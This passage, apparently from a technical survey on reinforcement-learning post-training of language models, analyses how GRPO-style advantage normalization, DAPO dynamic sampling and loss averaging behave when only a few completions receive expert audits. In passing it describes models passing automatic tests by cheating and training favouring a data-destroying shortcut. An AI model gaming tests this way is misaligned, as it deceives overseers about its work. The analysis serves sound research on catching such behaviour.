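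Graded rewards do show that loss, but with less damage than the algebra might suggest. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend films in reply to requests on Reddit. One of their reward schemes gave each title the fraction of human repliers who had also suggested it. If only one list in the group contains a matching title, that list gets the same advantage whether one person in 40 or all 40 named the title. One run that used this reward and divided by the group standard deviation diverged after about 850 steps. Another model, with controls on list length, trained normally, and dividing by the group standard deviation helped. Li, Jiang and colleagues call the amplification a worst case, not a typical outcome. It would be typical with rare audits and zero fill, because nearly every audited group would then have only one audited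 completion.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports faster improvement and higher peak reward without dividing by the group standard deviation, using graded rewards for every completion. It points out that the division gives rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 similar advantages to rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. *TIAR* (2026) measured how changing the reward for declining to answer affects the rest of the group. The change shifted the group's mean and standard deviation, and accuracy fell by 0.76%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the mean from that of the standard deviation.

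Experiments with few labels differ from auditing a single completion. *TraPO* (2025) comes close to fully supervised results with labels for 10% of its data, and *GeoMin* (2026) also combines a labelled set with a larger unlabelled one. In both, a label is the answer to a prompt, so the program can grade all completions of a labelled prompt but not those of an unlabelled one. No group's standard deviation therefore mixes an expert's verdict with entries that nobody has checked.

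## Choosing a different divisor or none

Dividing by the group standard deviation erases the size of a lone audited reward, so a developer who wants to keep that size needs a different divisor, or none. One batch of 1,024 completions in groups of eight is enough to compare the options. Suppose an expert audits two completions from different groups and gives one a reward of −100 and the other +1, while the program records zero for the remaining 1,022. After centring, the audited completions have −87.5 and +0.875. The table shows their final advantages, first when both audits fall in the same batch and then when each is the only audit in its batch:

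| Method | Same batch | Separate batches |
|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation (GRPO) | −2.65 and +2.65 | −2.65 and +2.65 |
| No division | −87.5 and +0.875 | −87.5 and +0.875 |
| Fixed constant $c$ | −87.5/$c$ and +0.875/$c$ | −87.5/$c$ and +0.875/$c$ |
| Batch standard deviation | −28.0 and +0.28 | −28.0 and +28.0 |
| Separate normalization, audit weight $w$ | −2.65$w$ and +2.65$w$ | −2.65$w$ and +2.65$w$ |
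| Group standard deviation, then weighting by 1/$p$ at $p$ = 1% | −265 and +265 | −265 and +265 |

The ratio between the two advantages matters more than their size, because optimizers such as AdamW largely cancel any factor common to all gradients. A method that preserves severity should keep the ratio at −100 to 1.

### No division, or division by a constant

Both options use the formula

$$\hat A_i = \frac{Y_i - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{group}}(Y)}{c},$$

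with $c = 1$ for no division. As long as the developer fixes $c$ before seeing the batch's rewards, it cannot depend on the audits, and the average gradient keeps the direction it would have under full auditing. Choosing a constant is equivalent to changing the learning rate, except that the penalty for leaving the reference model does not shrink with the advantages. The developer therefore has to divide $\beta$ by $c$ as well.

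Dividing by a constant $c$ scales signal and noise equally, so changing $c$ does not make the estimate more precise. The noise from the audit draw is still large. At a 1% audit rate, inverse-probability weighting turns a reward of −100 into an entry of −10,000. One such entry dominates its batch, because its squared advantage is 10,000 times that of an audited reward of +1. The developer can reduce this noise with a better fill value or an accurate proxy.

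A practical value for $c$ is the average standard deviation of earlier batches. This average is set before the current audits are drawn, so each update still has the right average direction. Step length does vary, because a batch with a −100 in it raises the divisor for a while, and the audits in the next few batches then have less effect on the update.

Keeping a separate constant for every prompt is riskier. It would bring back the unequal weighting of prompts and amplify noise where the model's rewards hardly vary. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves the amplification for advantages divided by a prompt's true reward standard deviation. The noise in the prompt's update is then at least proportional to the variance of the reward noise divided by the variance of the rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, the reward variance is 0.25 at 50% success and 0.0099 at 99%, so the same reward noise would count about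 25 times as much on the nearly solved prompt.

### The standard deviation of the whole batch

A popular compromise keeps the group mean but takes the divisor from all completions in the batch:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{Y_i - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{group}}(Y)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(Y)}.$$

In the example, the squared rewards add up to 10,001. The batch variance is about 9.76 and the standard deviation 3.12, which gives the advantages of −28.0 and +0.28. If the batch contains only the +1, the standard deviation falls to 0.031 and the same verdict has an advantage of +28.0. Dividing by the batch standard deviation therefore preserves relative size only within a batch. Likewise, inverse-probability weighted entries of 20 and 100 for correct short and long answers keep their ratio of one to five only if they share a batch.

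*TRiMS* (2026) uses the standard deviation of the rewards, as above. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes it after centring them, which would give a standard deviation of 2.92 instead of 3.12 here, and advantages of −29.9 and +0.30.

*TRiMS* trains models to reason in fewer tokens. Its strict length limit leaves some groups with a single rewarded completion, and dividing by the group's small standard deviation inflates that completion's advantage. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation instead multiplies the group's sum of squared advantages, which is 8 in a group of eight, by the ratio of the group variance to the batch variance. This reduces the sum for such groups when most others contain several successes. When audits are rare, it increases the sum, because nearly all groups contain only zeros. The standard deviation is 33.1 in the group with the −100 but 3.12 in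 the batch, so the sum of squares rises from 8 to about 897. A lone +1 gets the same increase.

Hu and colleagues defend the batch divisor by arguing that it is nearly constant in batches of around a thousand completions. They model $N$ rewards as a common baseline plus normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If reward $i$ deviates from the baseline by $\epsilon_i$, the expected squared divisor is

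$$\mathbb{E}[D^2 \mid \epsilon_i] = \frac{(N-1)^2}{N^2}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{N-1}{N^2}\,\epsilon_i^2.$$

The last term is the reward's influence on its own divisor. Its coefficient is 0.11 in a group of eight but only about 0.001 in a batch of 1,024, so a typical reward in the large batch barely affects the divisor, although an extreme one still does. A reward that deviates by more than about 32 times $\sigma$ (the square root of 1,023) contributes more than all the others together. For example, in a batch with ten audits of ±1 and zeros elsewhere, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so a reward of −100 is a thousand times the standard deviation. The divisor is stable only if the batch contains many audits of similar size, however many completions it has.

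This instability can still make training favour the worse behaviour. In the coding example from the previous section, shortcut A occasionally ends in a disaster worth −100, and the careful method B is much better on average. Suppose the model uses both equally often and each batch has exactly ten audits, all in different groups. Averaged over the possible outcomes, an audited completion gets an advantage of about 6.2 if it used A and 4.4 if it used B, so training still moves towards A. About 78% of batches contain no disaster, and in those each success gets an advantage of about 10. A disaster gets an advantage of at most 28 in magnitude, so it counts about three times as much as a success instead of a hundred times.

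In the same calculation, the preference switches to B only at about 30 audits per batch, or about 3,000 completions at a 1% audit rate. A rarer disaster with a proportionally larger penalty would require more audits per batch.

Splitting the batch into minibatches, each used for one update, makes the problem worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that many PPO-style programs compute these statistics separately for each minibatch, and that small minibatches give noisy values. If a program splits the 1,024 completions into four minibatches and the two audits fall in different ones, the advantages are −14 and +14. A developer who wants the batch divisor should therefore compute it before splitting the batch.

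### Normalizing proxy and audited rewards separately

When every completion also has a proxy reward, the program can normalize the two kinds of reward separately and add the results. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed this for training with several rewards at once. Applied to a proxy $h$ and an audited reward or correction $Y$, their formula is

$$\hat A_i = w_h\,\frac{h_i - \operatorname{mean}(h)}{\operatorname{std}(h)} + w\,\frac{Y_i - \operatorname{mean}(Y)}{\operatorname{std}(Y)},$$

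where the means and standard deviations come from the group and the developer chooses the weights $w_h$ and $w$. The program then normalizes the sums across the batch, so that advantages do not grow with the number of rewards. Some runs without this last step failed to converge.

The method addresses a loss of information similar to the one that occurs when only one completion is audited. Suppose there are two completions and two pass/fail rewards, and one completion earns neither reward. GRPO gives the completions advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (using the sample standard deviation) whether the other completion earns one reward or both. Normalizing each reward separately gives ±0.71 for one reward and ±1.41 for two. The advantages then reflect how many rewards a completion earned, but not the size of each reward. If the audited part has only one nonzero entry, dividing by that part's standard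 deviation still cancels the entry's size, so the expert's −100 has the same effect as a −1.

The main benefit of separate normalization is that the audit no longer dominates the proxy. *Decomposer* (2026), which uses the method to train a model that turns written music into programs, explains that if the rewards are added first, the one with the highest variance dominates the normalized sum. When audits are rare, the weighted correction has the highest variance. In the earlier example, an automatic test passed four of eight completions and an expert rejected one of the passes, after which the advantages of the other passes and the fails differed by only 0.06. With separate normalization and equal weights of 1, the rejected pass gets 1 − 2.65 = −1.65, each of the other passes gets 1.38 and each fail gets −0.62, so the other passes and the fails still differ by 2, as they did before the audit.

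But the correction is now too weak on average, because normalization has removed the factor of $1/p$ along with the severity. At an audit probability of 2%, the wrongly passed completion has an average advantage of 1 − 0.02 × 2.65$w$. With $w = 1$ this is 0.95, so training still reinforces the mistake. The average becomes negative only when $w$ exceeds about 19.

Tuning such weights by hand is difficult. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give correct answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight of the length reward changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by only 0.6 percentage points. A rule that gave the length reward only to correct answers worked better. The analogous rule for audits would give the proxy reward only to completions that satisfied the expert, but the program has no expert judgment of the unaudited completions.

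### Normalizing first and weighting afterwards

Another idea is to move the inverse-probability weight to the end, where the standard deviation cannot cancel it. The program computes ordinary GRPO advantages from unweighted rewards and then divides the advantage of an audited completion by its audit probability. For a lone audit this gives

$$\hat A_i = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(R_i)\sqrt{G-1}}{p_i}.$$

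When audits are rare, a completion receives this advantage with probability close to $p_i$, so its average advantage is about $\operatorname{sign}(R_i)\sqrt{G-1}$. This average no longer depends on the audit probability, but it still doesn't reflect the size of the reward.

The reordering corrects for unequal audit probabilities, but it restores the true objective only if the rewards are already ±1. In one example from the previous section, GRPO favoured flagged outputs, whose average reward was 0.2, over unflagged ones, which averaged 0.8, because experts audited flagged outputs more often. Weighting afterwards restores averages proportional to 0.2 and 0.8, so training now favours the unflagged outputs. In the other example, A and B have the same audit probability, so weighting afterwards multiplies both by the same constant, and training still favours the behaviour that destroys data.

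It also gives up the bound on advantages. In groups of eight, an audited completion gets an advantage of ±53 at an audit probability of 5% and ±265 at 1%. The developer again accepts large updates, but without the severity information that might justify them.

The order does help if the standard deviation comes from a source that the audits cannot affect, such as the proxy scores:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{1}{\operatorname{std}(h)}\Big[h_i - \operatorname{mean}(h) + \frac{Z_i}{p_i}(R_i - h_i)\Big].$$

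The divisor is fixed once the model has generated the group, so averaging over audits gives $(R_i - \operatorname{mean}(h))/\operatorname{std}(h)$, which preserves the size of the expert's correction. In the example with four passes and four fails, the wrong pass gets +1 when unaudited and 1 − 50/0.5 = −99 when audited. At an audit probability of 2%, that averages to −1, the same value as auditing every completion with this baseline and divisor. The proxy's standard deviation still weights prompts unequally, so the resulting update isn't the plain gradient of expected reward. The formula also needs another divisor when all proxy scores in a group are equal.

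No published experiment compares these orders for weighted audits. The closest is in *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025), which trains on a selected part of each group to save computation. For a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, computing the mean and standard deviation after the selection worked better than computing them before. The paper suggests this is because the advantages used in the update then sum to zero. But every completion had a reward, and the program selected completions for the spread of their rewards, so the result does not show where to apply an inverse-probability weight.

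### Comparisons of divisors in training

The largest comparison is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with rewards of ±1, in batches of 48 prompts with 16 completions each. In runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, the group divisor, the batch divisor and no division gave similar results. They chose the batch divisor because they considered it theoretically sound and it performed marginally better. They then tested their final recipe with the group divisor instead, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. The projected limit on the pass rate changed by at most 0.02, the margin of error they had estimated from three repeated runs.

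Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) reports a similar finding. It compares a minibatch divisor, the group divisor and no division, and finds no significant effect on test performance or on the growth of answer length. Mistral chose the minibatch divisor. Its final training used large batches, reduced in stages from about 8,000 completions to 2,000.

These null results are weak evidence about audits with graded severity. In a group of 16 with rewards of ±1, the standard deviation is 1 when half the answers are right and 0.48 when only one differs from the rest, so the group divisor can change the relative weight of two mixed groups by at most a factor of about two. In the batch at the start of this section, it changes the relative weight of two audits by a factor of 100.

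Smaller experiments have produced conflicting results. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, using 128 prompts with eight completions each. The batch divisor worked better than the group divisor at both sizes. In a separate test, removing the standard deviation made training more stable on easy problems, where rewards soon became nearly uniform, and made little difference on hard ones. They present these results as learning curves without repeated runs, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

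Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve competition problems with Python. Group centring with the batch divisor averaged 24.1% over five competitions, against 22.6% for GRPO. The two methods also used different penalties for leaving the reference model, so the divisor may not explain the gain. In another test, they trained on only 30 problems from the 2024 AIME. GRPO solved 95% of these, but its success rate on the 2025 problems was 0.4% even with 16 attempts each. REINFORCE++ reached 71% on the 2024 problems and 40% on the 2025 problems. This version of REINFORCE++ also replaced the group mean with the batch mean, so the test doesn't isolate the divisor either.

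*GPG* (2025), however, reports that group normalization worked better than batch normalization for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), by contrast, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 85% accuracy on the arithmetic game Countdown without the group divisor and 60% with it. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 84% without it and 86% with it.

Removing the divisor failed outright in one experiment. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. They used four completions per prompt and averaged each result over five runs:

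| Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Separate normalization (GDPO) | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training, but the reward scales suggest a more specific cause. Within a group, the correctness reward can vary by six points and the format reward by only one. Dividing by the group standard deviation enlarges the updates from groups whose completions differ only in format. Without that division, those updates stay small relative to the updates from correctness. A developer who combines a proxy with large audit corrections has the same imbalance. It is harmless if the corrections reflect the true objective, but the proxy's signal may then be too weak to learn from between audits.

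In the mathematics tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model also scored higher on AIME with separate normalization (29.4%) than with GRPO (23.1%), and gave fewer overlong answers (6.5% versus 10.8%). Before this training, the model scored 29.8%, so separate normalization shortened its answers while keeping accuracy about the same.

Recent open models do not share one convention. *DeepSeek-V3.2* and the Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* both use no divisor, and *Olmo 3* cites the Dr. GRPO argument about difficulty bias. All these models and experiments had a reward for nearly every completion. The Countdown-Code experiment in the previous section remains the closest evidence on random audits.

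### Bounded advantages and severity

Although the group divisor discards information about severity, it prevents any audited completion in a group of eight from having an advantage above 2.65, so one extreme verdict or typing error by the expert can't dominate an update. Bounded advantages also give less noisy estimates. In the example of A and B, separating the two behaviours' expected signs by two standard errors takes about ten audits of each, whereas separating their average rewards takes about 90. But the expected signs favour A, the wrong behaviour, so the extra precision only makes training settle on it sooner.

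Reducing the penalty would not make it easier to tell which behaviour is truly better. With −20 for a disaster instead of −100, B is still better on average, but the gap between the averages shrinks faster than the noise, and the developer would need about 230 audits of each behaviour. Most of the uncertainty arises because disasters are rare, and rescaling the reward does not change how often they occur.

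Large entries can still disrupt training, since a single update of that size may damage abilities unrelated to the audited mistake. For graded audits, a fixed constant or an average over earlier batches, combined with a good fill value or proxy, preserves severity and still lets the developer choose a cautious step size. The batch divisor is a reasonable substitute when most batches contain at least one of the severe verdicts that matter. If every verdict is +1 or −1 and all completions have the same audit probability, there is no severity to lose, and the group divisor's bounded advantages have little downside.

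## Handling groups whose rewards are all equal

When all the recorded rewards in a group are equal, every centred reward is zero, so every advantage is zero whatever the divisor. *ExTra* (2026) proves that such a zero-variance group contributes to the gradient only through the penalty for leaving the reference model, whatever value the rewards share. These groups are common even with full grading. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* estimates, from the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B on 215,608 mathematics problems, that 44% of groups of eight would be entirely right or entirely wrong. With a 1% audit rate and zero fill, more than 92% of groups of eight have equal recorded rewards.

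### Three causes of equal rewards

A partly audited group can have equal rewards because nobody audited it, because its only audited reward equals the fill value, or because several audits found the same reward. The table shows how often each occurs when the model is right half the time, rewards are 1 and 0, and unaudited completions are entered as 0:

| Cause | What the developer has learned | Share of zero-variance groups |
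|---|---|---|
| No audit | Nothing | 96.0% |
| One audit, equal to the fill value | One completion is wrong | 3.9% |
| Two or more audits, all equal to the fill value | Several completions are wrong | 0.07% |

If both audited completions succeeded, the group's rewards would still vary, because the six unaudited completions are entered as zeros. The variance would be zero if the program left unaudited completions out of the calculation.

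The training program receives eight zeros in all three cases, but the zeros are informative only if the completions were audited. With full grading, a model that is right half the time produces eight wrong answers in a row only 0.4% of the time, so eight zeros are strong evidence that the prompt is hard. At a 1% audit rate, eight zeros occur 100% of the time if the model is never right and 92% of the time if it is always right, so they provide almost no information about the prompt.

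A group with no audited completions should produce no update, because the weighted audits in other groups already represent its completions. Under zero fill, a group whose only audited completion failed also produces no update, but the average update over audits is still correct, as the earlier group of ten showed.

### DAPO's dynamic sampling

Many developers prefer to replace zero-variance groups. The best-known method is the dynamic sampling step of *DAPO*, which works as follows:

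1. Draw a batch of prompts and generate 16 completions for each.
2. Compare each final answer with the answer key, and record 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
3. Discard every group that is entirely right or entirely wrong, and put the others in a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds fewer than 512 groups, draw more prompts and repeat.
5. Compute the advantages and update the model on the full buffer.

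As a model improves, it answers more prompts correctly in every completion, so an ordinary batch contains fewer groups that contribute to the gradient. Refilling the batch keeps that number constant, which stops the gradient from becoming noisier.

In DAPO's ablation, a Qwen2.5-32B base model trained with plain GRPO scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. Four other changes, including a different loss average, raised this to 42%, and dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%, the largest gain credited to any one change. Because dynamic sampling was added last, the ablation doesn't show what it would add to plain GRPO. Dynamic sampling hardly changed total training time, because the model needed fewer updates and because the longest completions largely determine how long each round of generation takes.

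Later comparisons found smaller gains. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with groups of eight and measured accuracy on MATH. Accuracy was 65.0% with GRPO, 67.1% with zero-variance groups discarded, and 68.3% with those groups discarded and replaced, which took 1.8 times as much generation. Each figure varied by more than a percentage point between runs. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 45.9% with DAPO, 45.3% with GRPO using four completions per prompt, and 46.1% with GRPO using eight. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) concludes that dynamic sampling adds substantial computation and does not guarantee better task performance.

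Refilling requires far more completions when few groups qualify. In Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), *No Prompt Left Behind*, an 8-billion-parameter model could at first solve only about 2% of the problems in a batch, so dynamic sampling had to generate about 50 times as many groups as it kept. It made 32 updates with 1.5 times as many completions as GRPO used for 1,056 updates, and its average accuracy was 35.1%, against 49.9% for GRPO. When run for the same number of updates as GRPO, dynamic sampling used 5.3 times as many completions and reached 49.6%.

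### The cost of refilling with rare audits

With a 1% audit rate, only 7.7% of groups of eight contain an audit. Filling a batch of 512 such groups therefore takes about 512/0.0773 ≈ 6,630 prompts and 53,000 completions. If the program also discards audited groups whose entries are all equal, the cost depends on the model's success rate:

| Groups kept | Prompts | Completions | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
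| Any with an audit | 6,630 | 53,000 | 530 |
| Any with an audited success, at 90% success | 7,340 | 58,700 | 590 |
| Any with an audited success, at 50% success | 13,000 | 104,000 | 1,040 |
| Any with an audited success, at 10% success | 64,200 | 514,000 | 5,140 |
| Any with two or more audits | 190,000 | 1.5 million | 15,200 |

The last row is for a developer who excludes unaudited completions and so needs at least two verdicts to compare. The true figure is higher than the row shows, because some of those verdicts will agree.

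An ordinary batch of 512 groups contains about 41 audits. Refilling the batch until every group has an audit raises this to 530, but the expert still checks one in a hundred generated completions. With a fixed audit budget, a developer gets about one-thirteenth as many updates, each based on 13 times as many audits, so dynamic sampling is an inefficient way to use a larger batch.

If the fill value is constant and audits are assigned at random, the program can also avoid most of the generation by assigning audits first and generating completions only for the groups that will contain one. This takes 4,096 completions instead of 53,000, and the updates have the same distribution because the audit assignment does not depend on the completions. The method does not work if the audit probability depends on the completion, and it loses any signal that a proxy reward could have provided in the other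 groups.

### When filtering changes the objective

Discarding a group whose update is zero doesn't change the sum of the updates, but it can change the number the program divides that sum by and which prompt the program tries next.

Let $g$ be the update from a group for a randomly drawn prompt, with $g = 0$ for a zero-variance group, and let $\bar w$ be the probability that such a group is informative. To collect $B$ informative groups, the program draws $T$ prompts, where $T$ is random and averages $B/\bar w$. Wald's identity, a standard result about sums with a random number of terms, gives

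$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{T} g_k\Big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[T]}{B}\,\mathbb{E}[g] = \frac{1}{\bar w}\,\mathbb{E}[g].$$

Refilling from fresh prompts therefore increases the expected update without changing its direction. In the audit example, the update grows by a factor of about 13. With centring alone, it still points along the true gradient. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) proves the corresponding result for GRPO with its usual divisor, where refilling gives a larger step towards the same arcsine objective. If the program averages the reference-model penalty over the kept groups, the developer has to raise $\beta$ by the same factor to keep the balance between the reward term and the penalty.

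Groups whose rewards are all equal have no effect on the gradient, so when DAPO discards and replaces them, it doesn't reduce the share of the expected update that comes from very hard and very easy prompts. Xiong and colleagues argue instead that DAPO biases training towards prompts of medium difficulty, because very hard and very easy ones rarely survive the filter. A fair criticism is that refilling fails to recover a signal from the discarded groups.

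Retrying the same prompt until its group is informative does change the objective. If $w_q$ is the probability that a group for prompt $q$ is informative, the expected update from the group that the program finally keeps is

$$\mathbb{E}[g_q \mid \text{informative}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g_q]}{w_q}.$$

Each prompt's contribution is divided by its own chance of being informative. The table gives the resulting weights for groups of eight with centring alone, relative to a prompt with 50% success:

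| Success rate | Informative with full grading | Weight | Informative with 1% audits and zero fill | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57% | 1.7 | 7.0% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 99% | 1 | 3.9% | 1 |
| 10% | 57% | 1.7 | 0.80% | 4.9 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 12.8 | 0.08% | 49 |

With rare audits and zero fill, a group is informative only if it contains an audited success, so $w_q$ is nearly proportional to the success rate. Retrying then approximately maximises the average logarithm of the success rate, which strongly favours hard prompts. A developer who wants to keep the original objective can stop retrying as soon as a group contains any audit, whatever the verdict. Each group then has a 7.7% chance of ending the retries, whatever the prompt, so all prompts get equal weight. This works only if all prompts have the same audit probability. If experts audit one prompt's completions at 5% and another's at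 1%, retrying gives the less audited prompt 4.4 times as much weight, even though inverse-probability weighting had already corrected for the difference.

Xiong and colleagues choose the logarithmic objective deliberately. Their best method keeps generating answers to a prompt until it has a set number of right and wrong ones, uses all of them to estimate the success rate, and trains on four. It averaged 47.6% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, slightly above GRPO with 16 completions (47.3%), but each step took 2.8 times as long as GRPO with four. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) limits the computation used for retrying by inserting an earlier correct answer if none turns up. The search would be far longer with rare audits. If 10% of completions succeed and 1% are audited, finding one audited success takes 1,000 completions on average.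 Reusing a stored success would avoid some of this work, since the expert's verdict on it remains valid. But the current model did not generate that completion, so the program has to correct for the difference between its probability under the current model and under the model that generated it.

Filtering changes the objective, even if the batch is refilled, when it removes groups that would have produced an update. With audits, this can happen, for example, if you keep DAPO's rule that a group must contain a recorded success but use a better fill value. If each prompt has a fill value $f$ close to its success rate, a fraction $f$ of its expected gradient comes from audited failures. Discarding those failures leaves a prompt with a 90% success rate with a tenth of its proper weight, and a prompt with a 10% success rate with nine tenths.

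It is also a mistake to filter out equal-reward groups based on proxy rewards before auditing. Suppose 95% of the completions for a prompt pass an automatic test by cheating. In groups of eight, all the completions pass 66% of the time, and a program that discards these groups first will never send them to an expert. The remaining audits no longer represent the model's behaviour on that prompt. The developer should filter after the audit corrections, when a detected cheat has already made its group informative.

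### Methods that learn from equal rewards

Other methods keep zero-variance groups and assign them nonzero advantages. Le and colleagues' RL-ZVP rewards all the completions in an entirely right group and penalises all those in an entirely wrong one. The size depends on the entropy $H_{i,t}$ at each token, a measure of how uncertain the model was about what to write next:

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} \alpha H_{i,t} & \text{if all rewards are equal and positive},\\ -\alpha\,\big(\max_k H_{i,k} - H_{i,t}\big) & \text{if all rewards are equal and zero or negative.}\end{cases}$$

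The constant $\alpha$ is usually 0.1. Uncertain tokens, which often mark a choice between lines of reasoning, get the largest rewards and the smallest penalties. RL-ZVP raised average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks from 31.1% to 33.9% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 49.9% to 55.1% for an 8-billion-parameter model. On three of the benchmarks, replacing the entropy formula with plain advantages of +1 and −1 removed nearly all of the smaller model's gain.

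*NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead adds one imaginary completion with the maximum reward when computing the group's mean and standard deviation. In an entirely wrong group of eight, each real completion then has an advantage of $-1/\sqrt{8}$, or −0.35. The eight unread completions in a group of nine have the same advantage when the ninth is a lone audited success. The imaginary reward makes the real completions' advantages sum to less than zero in every group, so *NGRPO* limits negative updates more tightly than positive ones to keep training stable. It still divides by the standard deviation because fixed advantages, −1 for wrong answers and 0.1 for right ones, could make training collapse.

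On the 2025 AIME, NGRPO solved 10.9% of problems on the first attempt, against 10.0% for both GRPO and DAPO. Within 256 attempts it solved 60%, against 53%, a difference of two problems out of 30. A score summarizing results across all numbers of attempts rose from 28.3 for GRPO to 31.3. It was already 30.5 before entirely wrong groups were included, so most of the improvement came from changing the advantages in mixed groups.

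He and colleagues add several imaginary rewards, and more of them when zero-variance groups are common. Their method raised average accuracy by about four to six points over GRPO for models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. However, the GRPO baseline was weak in places. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 86.3% of GSM8K problems before training, but only 65.3% after GRPO and 69.7% after their method. They acknowledge that the imaginary rewards bias the gradient, but consider a biased update better than none.

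More recent methods look for finer distinctions between completions with the same reward. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) replaces entropy with a signal meant to predict whether each token is correct, and reports scoring an average of 3.2 points higher than RL-ZVP when training only on zero-variance groups. *EchoRL* extracts useful parts of verified successes from groups in which every completion is correct. ReLIFT, one of the methods compared in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), trains on a stronger model's solutions to the hardest questions. With a 0.8-billion-parameter model, ReLIFT scored 28.1% on language tasks and 46.9% on image tasks, while RL-ZVP scored 29.0% and 45.8%.

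### Applying these methods to unaudited groups

All these methods treat equal rewards as an assessment of the completions. When audits are rare, most groups with equal rewards contain no audited completions, so the fill value alone determines which formula applies. RL-ZVP would penalise every unaudited group if the fill value were 0 and reward every one if it were 0.9.

The loss of information can be calculated for the simplest case, a constant penalty $-c$ for each completion in a group of zeros. Let $s$ be a completion's score, $R$ its true reward of 1 or 0, $Y$ its recorded reward and $\mu$ the success rate. Then

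$$\mathbb{E}[-c\,s \mid R = 0] = \frac{c}{1-\mu}\,\nabla\mu, \qquad \mathbb{E}[-c\,s \mid Y = 0] = \frac{c\,p}{1-p\mu}\,\nabla\mu.$$

The left-hand formula applies to full grading, where penalising wrong answers raises the success rate. The right-hand formula applies to audits with zero fill. At 50% success and a 1% audit rate, its average update is about 200 times smaller, but the noise is about the same, so the developer would need roughly 40,000 times as many groups to measure it equally well. This small signal comes entirely from the audit results. In groups recorded as unaudited, a constant penalty produces an average update of exactly zero, because the gradient of the log-probability averages zero over the model's own completions.

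The noise matters because there are about 12 unaudited groups for every audited one. If scores are of similar size and audited groups keep GRPO's usual advantages, NGRPO's advantage of −0.35 in every unaudited group would add about 1.5 times as much noise as the audited groups produce. With so many zero-variance groups, the method of He and colleagues would add eight imaginary rewards to each, which would give every unaudited completion an advantage of −0.81 and add about eight times as much noise as the audited groups produce.

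A penalty that varies with the completion can also push training in a wrong direction. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) addresses groups in which every answer is wrong, which made up nearly 45% of its 16-completion groups early in training. Its method, LENS, penalises wrong answers more heavily when the model was more confident in them. This is sensible for known mistakes, but in an unaudited group it would teach the model to avoid confident answers, including correct ones.

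RL-ZVP has a similar problem. The entropy at a token depends only on the text before it, so the $H_{i,t}$ part of the penalty averages to zero if the program does not divide by length. The maximum entropy depends on the whole completion, so its part of the penalty does not average to zero. In unaudited groups, training would therefore discourage any completion with a very uncertain token, whether or not the answer was right.

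Methods that estimate a prompt's difficulty from its rewards make the same mistake at the prompt level. At a 1% audit rate, a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time has no recorded success in 93% of its groups. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gives more weight to prompts with low or zero observed success, and *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) changes the randomness of generation according to each prompt's history. Both would treat missing audits as evidence of difficulty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases the advantage of right answers to hard prompts after dynamic sampling, but even the easiest prompt would look hard if only one success in its group of eight were audited.

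The developer can still use a signal that predicts correctness without a verdict, as the one in *Beyond Entropy* is meant to, as a proxy reward and let weighted audits correct its errors. For audited failures, a fill value $f$ between 0 and 1 does what RL-ZVP and NGRPO are designed to do. With $f = 0.5$ and centring alone, a lone audited failure lowers the probability of the completion that the expert read, a group that nobody audited still produces no update, and the expected gradient remains correct.

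## Averaging the loss over tokens and completions

Each completion has one advantage, but the loss has a separate term for each token. The loss aggregation rule combines these terms, so it determines how much each completion counts. GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO each use a different rule. When every completion is graded, each batch contains graded completions of many lengths, so the differences partly average out. At a 1% audit rate, a batch of 1,024 completions has about ten audits, and the length of an audited completion can change its effect on the update by a factor of 16.

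### Three rules and the weights they give

Let $M_i$ be the sum of the clipped terms $M_{i,t}$ over all the tokens of completion $i$. Leaving out the reference-model penalty, the three objectives for one group are

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{M_i}{|o_i|},$$

$$J_{\text{DAPO}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{G} M_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{G}|o_j|},$$

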